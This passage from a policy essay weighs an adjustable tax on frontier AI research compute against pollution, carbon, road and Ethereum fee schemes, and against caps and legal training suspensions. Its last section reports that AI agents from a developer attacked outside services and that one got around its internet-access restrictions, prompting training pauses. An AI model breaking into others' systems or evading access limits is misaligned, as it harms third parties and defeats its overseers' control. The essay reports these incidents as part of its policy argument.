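In 2003 and 2004 the government capped the regional factor at 5.5, which a river would reach after nine misses, or four and a half years. It also made the increases smaller for rivers that had met part of their target, and left the sewerage companies' waste out of the total that determined the fee. That last change was fair to the factories, but the adjustment no longer responded to the largest source of organic waste.

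Sewerage companies later received further relief. A 2015 law, quoted in a decree that Ámbito Jurídico reproduces, returned their factor to 1 immediately if construction of treatment works fell behind for reasons outside their control. Minambiente's *Decreto 1553 de 23 de diciembre de 2024* (2024) changed the rules again and cites a transitional provision on the factor for these companies.

Guzmán-Cabrera and Flórez-Herrera (2019), in *Evaluación de la efectividad de la Tasa Retributiva (TR) como instrumento económico*, used data from 911 municipalities to study the pollution fee from 2010 to 2015. They found that differences in the fee explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in pollution. A 1 per cent higher fee was even associated with 0.13 per cent more organic waste and 0.20 per cent more solids. They concluded that the fee was not giving polluters a reason to pollute less.

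Their regression cannot establish this, however, because the rule raises the fee where a river misses its target. High pollution therefore leads to high fees, and the two would tend to go together even if every increase reduced pollution a little. Estimating the elasticity of demand for compute from market prices has the same problem. Almost a third of the original data was also missing.

They also found that in 2012 the authorities checked whether dischargers met their targets on only 35 per cent of the 699 stretches of water that received discharges in Colombia. On the rest, the factor stayed at 1, so the fee was not adjusted. The national average factor was between 1.2 and 1.7 throughout the period, far below the limit of 5.5, and it hardly changed when pollution jumped in 2013. The authorities still collected just 27 per cent of what they billed.

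The most recent assessment, OECD's *Towards green growth*, finds that low fees and weak collection still limit the effect of Colombia's scheme. The country's cities treated only 31.8 per cent of their waste water in 2021.

### Switzerland's levy on heating fuels

Switzerland has charged for the carbon dioxide from heating oil, natural gas and other fossil heating fuels since 2008. The target for emissions from these fuels is set as a percentage of their 1990 level. A litre of heating oil always releases about the same amount of carbon dioxide, so the tax base and the targeted emissions are almost the same, and officials can calculate both from fuel sales.

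The Swiss government first proposed a flat CO2 levy of 35 francs a tonne in 2005. The Swiss Federal Administration's *CO2 levy on heating fuels to be introduced as of January 2008* describes how Parliament instead chose a levy that would start at 12 francs, or about 3 cents per litre of heating oil, and rise to 24 francs in 2009 and 36 in 2010 if emissions fell too slowly. Droit-bilingue.ch's *Ordinance of 30 November 2012 for the Reduction of CO2 Emissions* (2012) sets out the conditions for the later steps. Switzerland skipped the 24-franc step but made all the later increases.

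| From January | Francs per tonne | Condition for the increase |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 12 | Emissions in 2006 less than 6% below 1990 |
| 2010 | 36 | Too small a reduction by 2008 |
| 2014 | 60 | Emissions in 2012 above 79% of 1990 |
| 2016 | 84 | Emissions in 2014 above 78% (72 francs if between 76% and 78%) |
| 2018 | 96 | Emissions in 2016 above 73% (120 francs if above 76%) |
| 2022 | 120 | Emissions in 2020 above 67% |

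Le News' *Big rises in Swiss carbon tax from 1 January 2016* (2015) put heating emissions at 78.6 per cent of their 1990 level. If they had been 0.6 percentage points lower, the 2016 increase would have taken the levy to 72 francs instead of 84. Heating depends on the weather, so the environment office also publishes weather-corrected figures. With fixed thresholds, a small error in that correction can change the rate by a whole step for two years. A formula that adjusts the rate in proportion to the gap between emissions and the target would avoid this.

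The levy seems to have worked, though modestly. Economists have compared Switzerland with a weighted mix of other countries, chosen to resemble it before 2008. They estimate that the levy reduced heating emissions by an average of 6.5 per cent between 2008 and 2021, most clearly after the 2014 increase. Part of the effect may come from how the government spends the revenue. According to the Federal Office for the Environment's *CO2 levy*, a third of it, up to 450 million francs, pays for renovations and renewable energy in buildings. The rest goes back to residents and businesses regardless of how much fuel they use.

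Large emitters are exempt from the levy if they belong to an emissions trading scheme or accept a binding reduction target. IEA's *CO2 Act* explains that a company that misses its target must pay the levy retroactively on every tonne above it. Because of these exemptions, the levy covers only about 40 per cent of national emissions. Sila, in an analysis for the OECD, reports that Switzerland narrowly missed its 2020 goal, cutting emissions by 19.6 per cent instead of 20, and that industry was the only sector to meet its own target, while buildings, which the levy was mainly meant to change, missed theirs.

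In June 2021 Swiss voters rejected a revised climate law by 51.6 per cent to 48.4. It would have allowed the levy to rise as high as 210 francs, which was one of the opponents' main arguments, along with higher motor fuel prices. According to Swissinfo, figures released soon afterwards showed that emissions from heating fuels in 2020 were 31 per cent below 1990 levels. The existing law required 33 per cent, so the last increase it provided for still took effect, raising the levy to 120 francs.

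It was also the last automatic increase. FOEN's *CO2 statistics* says that the rule applied to emissions between 2008 and 2020 and that current legislation does not provide for further increases. The rate is still 120 francs, according to FOEN. Switzerland again has an ordinary fixed carbon tax, at ten times the original rate.

### Singapore's road charges

Drivers in Singapore pay a charge when they pass under an electronic gantry, and the amount depends on the place and the half-hour. The Land Transport Authority (LTA) sets the charge based on traffic speeds. LTA's *Revised ERP Rates from 23 March 2026* lists the speeds it considers best as 45 to 65 kilometres an hour on expressways and 20 to 30 on other main roads. The charge should go up when traffic is slower than this, and can come down when traffic is faster, because the road then has room for more cars.

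LTA reviews the charges every quarter, according to the motoring magazine Torque, and most changes are one Singapore dollar. In an earlier example, LTA lowered several morning charges by 50 cents or a dollar and introduced a one-dollar charge on an evening route that had been free (OneShift, *SG*, 2014). Recent changes have mostly been increases, apart from discounts in school holidays.

New rates take effect quickly, about two months after the end of the month whose traffic justified them. LTA raised nine charges from 2 January based on speeds measured in October (*Revised ERP Rates from 24 November 2025*, 2025), and it raised charges from 29 June because traffic was slow in April (*Revised ERP Rates from 2 June 2026*, 2026).

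The holiday discounts work differently, because LTA lowers the charges in advance when it expects less traffic, and then restores them. The scheduled increase in a compute levy would work the same way in the other direction.

Raising a charge a dollar at a time can be slow to solve a problem. LTA's *Revised ERP rates from 28 August 2023* (2023) raised one charge on the Kallang–Paya Lebar Expressway from 5 to 6 dollars. Two years later, LTA's *Revised ERP Rates from 1 September 2025* still described southbound speeds there as persistently too low, and in March 2026 the charge for an earlier half-hour at the same place rose from 3 to 4 dollars. Regular reviews can therefore leave a road outside its target range for years. Drivers may still have responded to the charge, since growing traffic could explain the delay.

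LTA also decides when to act. It stopped charging around Orchard Road, the main shopping district, during the COVID lockdown of April 2020. Nearly six years later, speeds there were persistently below the target range, but LTA was still only monitoring them. Under a strict formula, LTA would have brought the charge back much earlier.

### Ethereum's base fee

Ethereum is a cryptocurrency platform that also runs small programs for its users. It records transactions in groups called blocks, and every full participant's computer repeats all the calculations in each block. If blocks were too large, only people with powerful computers could take part. Ethereum therefore limits the computation in each block, measured in units called gas.

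Since 2021 users have paid a base fee for each unit of gas. The target is a block half as large as the maximum, and a formula changes the fee after every block:

new fee = old fee × [1 + 0.125 × (block size − target) / target].

A full block is twice the target, so it raises the fee by 12.5 per cent, while an empty block lowers it by the same percentage. Since a new block appears about every 12 seconds, a run of full blocks doubles the fee in a little over a minute.

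The fee does not always settle. *Dynamical Analysis of the EIP-1559 Ethereum Fee Market* (2021) shows, through theory and simulations, that the fee is stable under some conditions and chaotic under others, depending on how strongly it reacts, which the number 0.125 sets. If most users will pay almost the same price, a fee slightly below that price fills the block. The next fee is then slightly too high, so nearly everyone waits and the block is empty. The fee then falls and they return. Researchers have observed this alternation of full and empty blocks on the real network.

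Leonardos, Reijsbergen and colleagues (2022) proved in *Optimality Despite Chaos in Fee Markets* that when the fee does not settle, blocks exceed the target on average, but by no more than about 6.3 per cent. The actual excess was 2.9 per cent at first, and 2.0 per cent after Ethereum changed how it produces blocks in 2022.

The excess comes from a small flaw in the formula. An empty block followed by a full one lowers the fee by 12.5 per cent and then raises it by 12.5 per cent, which leaves it at 0.875 × 1.125 = 98.4 per cent of where it began. With equal numbers of full and empty blocks, the fee would keep drifting down and attract more users. It stays level only when there are about 17 full blocks for every 15 empty ones, which puts the average block about 6 per cent above target.

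Leonardos and colleagues show that a formula with equal steps on a logarithmic scale removes the excess. A full block would still multiply the fee by 1.125, but an empty one would divide it by 1.125, so the two would cancel. The rule for a compute levy in the previous section already has this property, because it changes the logarithm of the price.

### The schemes and a compute levy

The table compares the four schemes. Its last row shows how much research compute would grow between two reviews if it grew 5-fold a year, as in the earlier illustrations.

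| | Colombia | Switzerland | Singapore | Ethereum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Total waste in each river | Heating emissions relative to 1990 | Range of traffic speeds | Blocks half full |
| Tax base | Kilograms discharged | Carbon dioxide from heating fuels | Passing a gantry at a given time | Gas used |
| Adjustment | Factor rises by 0.5 after a miss | Steps fixed in advance | Usually one dollar, up or down | Up to 12.5%, up or down |
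| Range of rates | 1 to 5.5 times the minimum | 12 to 120 francs a tonne | 0 to 6 dollars in the examples above | No ceiling |
| Result | Less pollution in some regions; cause disputed | Emissions about 6.5% lower | Some roads still too slow | Average 2 to 3% above target |
| Later fate | Ceiling added; factor often left at 1 | Automatic increases ended | Still in use, with discretion | Still in use |
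| Undoing an overshoot | Possible as the river recovers | Hardly possible, but each one is small | Within hours | Within minutes |
| Time between reviews | Six months | Usually two years | Three months | One block |
| Growth of compute in that time | 2.2-fold | 25-fold | 1.5-fold | Almost none |

Of the four, only Colombia relied on payers to measure the quantity themselves, as a compute levy would have to. An AI authority would at least have fewer records to check. Blackman's figures suggest that Colombia had about 46,000 potential payers, most of whom never received a bill, whereas a handful of companies do most frontier research.

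With so few payers, a single developer that did not respond to the levy could also make the target much harder to meet, a problem similar to the one with Colombia's sewerage companies. Suppose that OpenAI, with 28 per cent of the five largest developers' capacity, carried on as though there were no levy, perhaps because a court had suspended its payments. After one year, the target requires total compute to be half of what it would have been without the levy. If that untaxed total were 100 units, the other four would have to shrink from 72 units to 22. With an elasticity of 1, this would require a levy on them of about 227 per cent instead of 100 per cent. After two years, the target is a quarter of untaxed compute, which is less than OpenAI's share alone, so the authority would miss it even if the other four stopped altogether. Colombia left the sewerage companies out of the total, but an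 AI authority could hardly leave out the largest developer.

The other schemes also collect their money more easily than Colombia's did. Ethereum rejects a transaction that does not offer the base fee, Singapore charges drivers at the gantry, and the Swiss levy is part of the fuel bill. Colombia billed polluters after the pollution had happened. A developer that owns its data centres would also pay afterwards, once the quarter's research was finished. Unlike many Colombian sewerage companies, it could afford to pay, but it could also afford a long lawsuit. Congress could reduce this risk by requiring a deposit at the start of each quarter, based on the number of chips the developer controls.

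The people who collect a charge need a reason to do it well. Most Colombian authorities kept the fees they collected, which encouraged them to look for dischargers, although the fees made up only about 1 per cent of their revenue. Ethereum instead destroys its base fee, because the people who assemble blocks could gain by colluding with users to get around the system if they received it. An AI authority funded from the levy should have a fixed budget, so that it doesn't gain when developers do more research.

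### Slow growth and reversible mistakes

Switzerland could wait two years between decisions because heating emissions change slowly. They fell by about 2 per cent a year from 2014 to 2020, so if the levy was too low, emissions were a few percentage points above their path by the next review. Research compute could grow 5-fold a year, or 25-fold over the same two years. Singapore's timetable would suit a compute levy far better, but compute growing at that rate would still rise by about 31 per cent in the two months between measuring and charging.

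Adjusting an AI levy as quickly as Ethereum adjusts its fees would not help much. Ethereum's users can respond within seconds because most of them lose little by waiting a minute, but developers with half-built data centres cannot respond that quickly.

Hitting the target on average, as Ethereum does, would also be much less reassuring for AI. Alternating full and empty blocks are harmless because a computer that struggles with one block can catch up during the next. A developer that did twice its allowed research in one quarter and none in the next would be on target on average, but it would keep everything it had learned in the first quarter. The compute authority therefore has to consider the size of each overshoot as well as the average.

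Mistakes in the Colombian and Singaporean schemes are also mostly reversible. A river recovers its oxygen once the waste stops, and a traffic jam clears within hours. Carbon dioxide accumulates, as AI research does. But when Switzerland missed its 2020 threshold by two percentage points, the excess was about half a million tonnes, too little to make a noticeable difference to the climate. A single frontier developer that overshot by a similar proportion would probably do no harm either. But one that exceeded its path several times over might develop a system that nobody could control, and raising the levy the next quarter would not undo that.

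### How high a rate can go

The Swiss levy reached about 30 cents per litre of heating oil after 14 years, which is 30 per cent if the oil costs one franc before the levy. On the path in the earlier illustrations, with an elasticity of 1, a compute levy would pass 30 per cent in less than five months and reach 700 per cent in three years. None of the three governments has tried a comparable increase.

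Voters might tolerate a compute levy more easily than the Swiss levy, because it would not appear on their heating bills. Colombia also had to consider the cost to poor households. Blackman cites a projection that the fee, at 5.5 times the minimum, would add 94 per cent to the poorest customers' sewerage bills in Bogotá and 11 per cent to the richest customers' bills.

A government would find it harder to resist the companies paying a compute levy than to resist voters. Colombia's sewerage companies had far less money than AI developers have, but they lobbied against the fee through their national association and went to court several times, and the government repeatedly gave them concessions.

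Switzerland is the most useful precedent for resisting such pressure. The increase to 120 francs took effect despite a lost referendum because Parliament and the government had set the rate and the condition for triggering it years before. This supports writing a compute levy's increases into the first law, including rates that the legislature hopes never to need. The Swiss increases stopped once the levy reached the highest scheduled rate, even though emissions had just missed their target again.

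## How the method fails and what can back it up

Trial and error works only if people survive the errors. Baumol and Oates wrote that if the first tax left a river too dirty, "one would simply raise the tax rates", but nobody could do that after a permanent catastrophe.

In their later paper, Oates and Baumol accepted a version of this objection. They found the case for charges compelling when officials have enough time to adjust them. But they thought direct controls might be necessary when a threat is grave and time is short, because officials cannot accurately predict how much or how quickly polluters will respond to a charge.

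### Missing a target and setting it too high

Research compute can exceed its path because the levy is too low. It can also stay exactly on a path that was never safe.

A levy that is too low shows up in the next compute reports, but the government loses time before it can correct the error. Suppose officials assume an elasticity of 1 when it is 0.5, so that compute settles 54 per cent above its path, as in the earlier example. If the path grows 2.5-fold a year, developers reach each level of compute between five and six months early. A government that hoped to gain a year loses nearly half of it. Officials can still raise the levy and bring compute back to the path, but developers keep what they learned in the meantime.

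Suppose that research compute becomes dangerous at ten times today's level. A target that allows 2.5-fold growth a year passes that level halfway through the third year. Until then, every quarterly report shows compute on target, so the levy rises only as scheduled. Tests of the models might reveal that the target is too high, but if they don't, the first sign could be the catastrophe itself.

The objection is therefore weaker against the search for a rate than against the choice of a target. Officials can find the levy that meets a target from compute figures alone, without waiting for any harm, provided the path leaves room for an error of several months, but those figures don't show which target is right. A fixed cap, or any other limit short of a ban, has the same weakness, because someone has to choose the number. Anyone who believes that the next models could already be catastrophic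 should want a ban rather than a levy.

For AI, it is safer to begin with a strict path and loosen it as evaluators learn to test the models, whereas Baumol and Oates would tighten a standard that proved cheap to meet. An overly strict path delays benefits, including medical ones, but a government can discover and correct that mistake.

### Rushing before an increase

Developers save more by running experiments before the levy rises when the rise is larger. If a levy of 100 per cent begins on a single day, an experiment costs half as much the day before. On the quarterly schedule described earlier, the levy adds 19 per cent to the price each quarter, but compute itself gets cheaper, so developers pay only about 8 per cent more for each FLOP. Running an experiment a quarter early therefore saves about 7 per cent.

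Few developers would reorganise their research for that, and most could not easily do so. felipecalerof notes that the industry is already short of compute. A developer in a rush would have to take chips away from its customers.

Rushing could still mislead officials. Suppose developers would use 100 units a quarter without a price rise, but the price including the levy rises by 19 per cent between the first quarter and the second. If the elasticity is 0.5 and nobody rushes, use falls to about 92 units. If developers bring 10 units forward, they use 110 in the first quarter and 82 in the second. Officials who compare the two quarters will calculate an elasticity of about 1.7 and schedule increases that are far too small.

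A jump in research before a rate increase, followed by a drop of similar size, is a sign that developers moved work forward to avoid the higher rate. To avoid being misled by this shift, officials can judge the response over a full year. The law could also apply the new rate early, in the last quarter before an increase, to any research above a developer's normal growth. This would remove most of the gain from moving work forward.

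### Large developers and the future rate

A developer as large as OpenAI can influence the rate it will pay. In a footnote, Baumol and Oates cite the economist Peter Bohm, who discussed in 1970 what can go wrong when a firm takes this influence into account.

Later economists studied this for taxes that adjust automatically, and *Using Automatic Tax Changes to Control Pollution Emissions* (Vossler, Suter and Poe, 2013) summarises several of their theoretical papers, including Karp and Livernois (1994). A firm that cuts its pollution more than the current tax justifies makes the tax look higher than necessary, so the authority lowers it. The firm gives up some profit now and pays less tax later.

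The rule for a compute levy shows how strong this motive would be. Suppose compute costs $1 a unit and the levy is 100 per cent, so a developer pays $2. If it uses one unit less this quarter, the rule lowers the levy slightly, and the reduction fades over the following quarters as total use recovers. Ignoring growth and interest, the developer's total saving per unit is

saving = price including levy × developer's share of the total / elasticity.

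With an elasticity of 1, OpenAI's share of 28 per cent gives a saving of 56 cents. An extra unit therefore really costs OpenAI $2.56, compared with $2.20 for SpaceXAI, whose share is about 10 per cent. The constant k does not appear in the formula, because a gentler rule gives a smaller reduction that lasts longer.

This does little harm to the target. OpenAI limits its research more than its smaller competitors do, the levy settles at a lower rate, and the others do the research OpenAI gives up. Total research stays on its path but costs more than necessary.

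A developer might also do extra research to make its rivals pay more. If OpenAI used 10 per cent more, the total would rise by 2.8 per cent and, with k at 0.4, everyone's price, including its own, would rise by about 1.1 per cent. That seems an expensive way to hurt a competitor, but the richest company in a race might consider it.

Strategic restraint would be hard to distinguish in the data from an ordinary response to the levy. It would be easiest to recognise if the largest developers' use dipped before a scheduled revision of the path and then rebounded, while smaller developers' use did not. Officials could remove the motive by basing each developer's rate on the other developers' research. But a developer that exceeded its share would then raise every rate except its own, so each developer would also need its own cap.

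Kennedy, Laplante and Whittington (2010), in *Simple Pricing Schemes for Pollution Control under Asymmetric Information*, prefer a price schedule that never changes, partly because firms can game an adjustable tax. But a permanent schedule is hardly possible for compute, which grows fivefold a year. Karp (2026) proposes a "smart tax" that would achieve the best outcome even when a few polluters act strategically, but the best outcome depends on the damage, which nobody knows for AI.

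### Equipment built for the wrong rate

Bohm and Russell point out in *Comparative Analysis of Alternative Policy Instruments* (1985) that errors in the search for the right charge make the programme more expensive, because firms buy equipment in large units and cannot fully recover what they spent if the charge changes.

The Wisconsin River provides an example. In Dorcey (1973), in *Effluent Charges, Information Generation and Bargaining Behavior*, the main polluters on a 180-mile stretch are thirteen pulp and paper mills. Treatment plants came in only a few types. For a typical town, a plant that removed 85 per cent of the waste cost 8 cents a pound and one that removed 90 per cent cost 10 cents. Any charge between 8 and 44 cents would lead the town to build the first plant, and a higher one would lead it to build the second. No charge would produce a cut of 50 per cent. Dorcey compared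 the yearly cost of several ways to reach the same standard:

| Method | Cost a year |
|---|---|
| Cheapest possible plan | $3.7 million |
| A separate charge for each mill | $4.8 million |
| A charge for each of three zones | $5.5 million |
| One charge for the whole river | $6.4 million |
| The same treatment ordered for everyone | $7.0 million |

The single charge saves only about 8 per cent compared with treating everyone alike. According to Dorcey, raising a charge in steps would cost at least as much as the zoned charges. The two would cost the same only if the plants built under the early, low charges also suited the final charge.

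Compute is easier to repurpose than a treatment plant. A developer with too many chips for research can use them to serve customers or rent them out. The path also keeps rising, so a developer with 50 per cent more research capacity than it can afford to use will need all of it within about five months.

Methods for saving compute are harder to undo. If officials mistakenly raise the levy to 300 per cent and then lower it to 100, developers will keep the techniques they found while compute was expensive and apply them to more compute. Setting the levy too high for a time could therefore speed up progress later. Officials might notice that use recovers after the cut while models need less compute for the same results, but by then it would be too late to do anything about it, so they can only avoid large swings in the levy.

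Bohm and Russell also show why the levy should have one rate. With ten polluters and three possible levels of discharge each, officials would have more than 59,000 combinations to try. A separate rate for each developer, adjusted for how dangerous its work seemed, would create the same problem.

### Releasing an overhang

felipecalerof's main worry about temporary slowdowns is the overhang. While a government restrains research, chips and algorithms keep improving. When the restraint ends, developers can suddenly afford much larger runs and use better methods on them, so progress is faster for a while than it would have been without any slowdown.

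The timing matters because of what felipecalerof calls the critical window, a range of capabilities in which preparation is especially useful but the models are not yet dangerous. Suppose the window runs from 25 to 125 times today's research compute. Without a levy, compute grows 5-fold a year and crosses the window in the third year. With the levy, compute reaches only 6.25 times today's level after two years. If the government then abolishes the levy and developers catch up to the no-levy path within six months, they enter the window about four months late but leave it on the original date, so the slowdown cuts the time for preparation from twelve months to eight.

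felipecalerof acknowledges several reasons why the overhang might be smaller. Chip makers improve their products partly through experience and large-scale production, so years of weaker demand would slow them down too. If chips are scarce anyway, demand may stay above supply throughout. A gradual slowdown also builds up less unused potential than a complete stop, because developers keep using some of the improvements. These are guesses about a complicated industry, as the post admits.

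The narrow tax base recommended earlier makes the problem worse, however. If the levy covers only research, developers still buy chips but use them to serve customers. After a repeal, they could switch those chips back to research within weeks, whereas building new data centres would take about two years.

Unlike a cap, a levy at least lets officials measure the overhang. If the elasticity is 1 and they need a levy of 300 per cent to keep research compute on its target path, abolishing the levy would eventually quadruple research compute. Officials can also release the overhang slowly. If they lowered the levy just fast enough for compute to grow 10-fold a year, a fourfold overhang would take two years to disappear. But 10-fold growth is still very fast, and a legislature that had turned against the levy might not wait that long.

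A larger overhang also makes the levy harder to enforce. felipecalerof points out that as the restricted capabilities become cheaper to reach, more companies and countries can reach them, and each gains more by breaking the rules.

### Refusing to raise the levy

Dorcey singled out the 1971 paper as a particularly optimistic account of adjustable charges. He expected officials to start with a charge that was much too low and then delay the increases, and he thought any period of toughness would be temporary. Polluters have more time and money for negotiation than people who want a clean river. They can argue that they need years to pay off the equipment they bought in response to the first charge. Officials who don't yet know what a higher charge would achieve will find it hard to disagree, and they will have to deal with the same companies for years.

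Dorcey had no adjustable charge to study, so he relied on experience with ordinary pollution rules. The later evidence is mixed. Colombia's concessions to its sewerage companies fit his prediction well, but Singapore has raised its road charges regularly. Singapore's charges are small and the people who pay them are scattered, so Colombia is probably the better guide to an AI levy.

Each delay in raising the levy makes the next decision harder. Suppose the elasticity is 1 and the government freezes the levy when it reaches 100 per cent after one year. A year later, research compute is twice what the path allows, and the levy needed to bring it back is 300 per cent. Ministers who would not raise the price by 19 per cent in one quarter would then have to double it.

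The failure is easy to see if the authority publishes the rate the formula gives next to the rate developers pay. Loosening the path or exempting more research would hide the failure, so the authority should also report compute against the original path. Publicity may not change the government's mind, which is one reason to have a second limit that does not depend on the levy.

Dorcey proposed giving each polluter a fixed limit, working out the cheapest plan for the whole river, and sharing the costs fairly. Companies could challenge the figures but would have to show their own. His study of the river cost only a quarter of a million dollars. Engineers can list the prices of treatment plants, but nobody can draw up a similar list of what each AI experiment is worth.

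### Permits with a minimum and a maximum price

Roberts and Spence (1976), in *Effluent charges and licenses under uncertainty*, combined permits and charges so that each would limit the other's errors. In the simplest version, as Kennedy and colleagues describe it, the authority issues a fixed number of tradable permits. A firm that discharges more than its permits allow pays a penalty on each extra unit, and a firm that discharges less receives a smaller payment for each unused permit. No firm will pay more for a permit than the penalty or sell one for less than the payment, so the permit price stays between the two.

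For example, firms X and Y together discharge 200 units. The authority issues 100 permits and sets a penalty of 150 and a payment of 50.

| Cost of cutting | Permit price | Total discharged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half what the authority expected | 50 | 90 | The authority pays for 10 unused permits |
| As expected | 91 | 100 | Firms use every permit |
| Twice what the authority expected | 150 | 117.5 | Firms pay the penalty on 17.5 units |

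Firms cut more than the authority required if cutting is cheap, and can exceed the total at a known price if it is expensive. Within these limits the market sets the price, so the authority does not need several quarters of trial and error to find it.

The authority would need to know a lot about firms' costs to choose the best penalty and payment. An AI authority could settle for reasonable values, as it does with the target. With only a few developers, the permit market might work badly, because a large developer could buy permits to keep them from its rivals. Limiting how many permits each developer may hold would help.

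Kennedy and colleagues tested the combination in 30,000 simulations with two firms. On average, it came slightly closer to the lowest possible total of cleaning costs and damage than a fixed schedule that raises the price as each firm pollutes more, but its worst result was worse. A single fixed tax did worst, but its total still averaged less than 1 per cent above the minimum. Damage rises smoothly in their model, so the results do not show how large the losses would be if the harm arrived all at once.

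The penalty is also a price, and a developer racing its competitors might pay it. The combination is therefore a good way to manage uncertain costs but a poor defence against a catastrophe. To guard against a catastrophe, the regulator has to prohibit developers from exceeding the upper limit instead of charging them for it.

### A cap above the path

For harms with a threshold, Oates and Baumol recommended a ceiling that each polluter may never exceed, combined with a tax that encourages it to stay well below. While the tax works, the ceiling has no effect and cuts still happen where they are cheapest. If the tax fails, the ceiling still limits each polluter's emissions. Administering both costs little extra because officials can use the same measurements.

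A city, for example, can keep its air safe at lower cost by combining a tax on smoke with direct limits when the wind drops. With a tax alone, it would have to set the rate high enough to keep the air safe on the stillest day of the year, and factories would make expensive, unnecessary cuts on every windy day.

For compute, the uncertain quantity is the elasticity. A cautious authority assuming an elasticity of 0.5 would charge 300 per cent after one year. If the elasticity were really 1, developers would do only half the research the path allows. With a cap in reserve, the authority could charge 100 per cent and accept the risk that this is too low.

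The distance between the cap and the path determines the most time that can be lost. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year, a cap 25 per cent above the path limits the loss to about three months, a cap 50 per cent above it to just over five months, and a cap at twice the path to nine months. A very tight cap would often take effect by accident and make the levy largely redundant. A cap about 50 per cent above the path seems reasonable to start with, because it would apply in the case where compute settles 54 per cent too high but leave ordinary errors to the levy.

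Each developer needs its own cap, since a limit on the total would not determine which developers had to stop. In the earlier example, OpenAI ignores the levy and uses 28 of the 50 units the path allows, so the other four developers face a levy of 227 per cent. OpenAI's share of the path is 14 units, so a cap 50 per cent above that share would limit it to 21 units. The others could then use 29, and their levy would fall to about 148 per cent.

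A cap on single training runs would add some protection against cheating. felipecalerof argues that a company could disguise many small experiments as customer service more easily than one enormous run. The cap would also take effect sooner than limits on research, which slow the discovery of new methods only over the medium to long term.

Oates and Baumol had in mind a threshold that officials know fairly well, but officials don't have that knowledge about AI. The cap guarantees that developers will not go far beyond the path, but the path itself may not be safe.

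### Suspending training after an incident

A government can also pass a law that suspends training if a defined event occurs. Oates and Baumol wanted cities to prepare emergency limits on cars and incinerators before the air turned dangerous, since nobody could draft a law during the emergency. felipecalerof similarly suggests automatic "circuit-breakers" for AI.

The companies' behaviour in 2026 suggests how this might work. After OpenAI's agents attacked outside services in July, the company stopped part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic reported that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). In September another OpenAI agent got around restrictions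 on its internet access, and the company then announced a much wider pause for its most capable models (*OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, Press Trust of India, 2026).

These pauses show that a developer can stop particular kinds of training quickly, so a legal suspension is practical. But they are almost no evidence of how developers would respond to a levy. The companies stopped because their own systems had broken into other people's computers, which threatened their reputations and invited regulation, not because compute had become more expensive. A developer that stops for two weeks after such an accident may still pay a levy of 300 per cent to stay ahead when nothing has gone wrong.

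They also do not make a levy unnecessary. Oates and Baumol thought that appeals to conscience could work well in a sudden emergency, but that moral purpose would soon fade. They also warned that voluntary action could draw public support away from stronger measures. By November 2026 a newer OpenAI model topped the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the pauses had not held back the company's releases for long.

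A law that suspends training after a specified event would have to define that event narrowly enough that companies could not argue about it for weeks. The trigger could be an AI system gaining access to an outside computer without permission, or research compute exceeding its cap. The first trigger would give companies a reason to conceal incidents, so the penalty for concealment should be much heavier than the cost of a suspension. An independent evaluator, not the developer, should decide when training may resume.

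Even a good rule is useless if no smaller incident comes before a catastrophe. City officials can see the wind drop and know it will rise again, but there may be no such warning of a dangerous model.

The levy's adjustment rule also has to allow for suspensions. If every developer stopped all research for two weeks of a thirteen-week quarter, compute would fall about 15 per cent below its path. With k at 0.4, the correction would cut the price including the levy by about 6 per cent, making research cheaper just after an incident. Officials should lower that quarter's target by the same 15 per cent, so that the levy is unchanged when training resumes.
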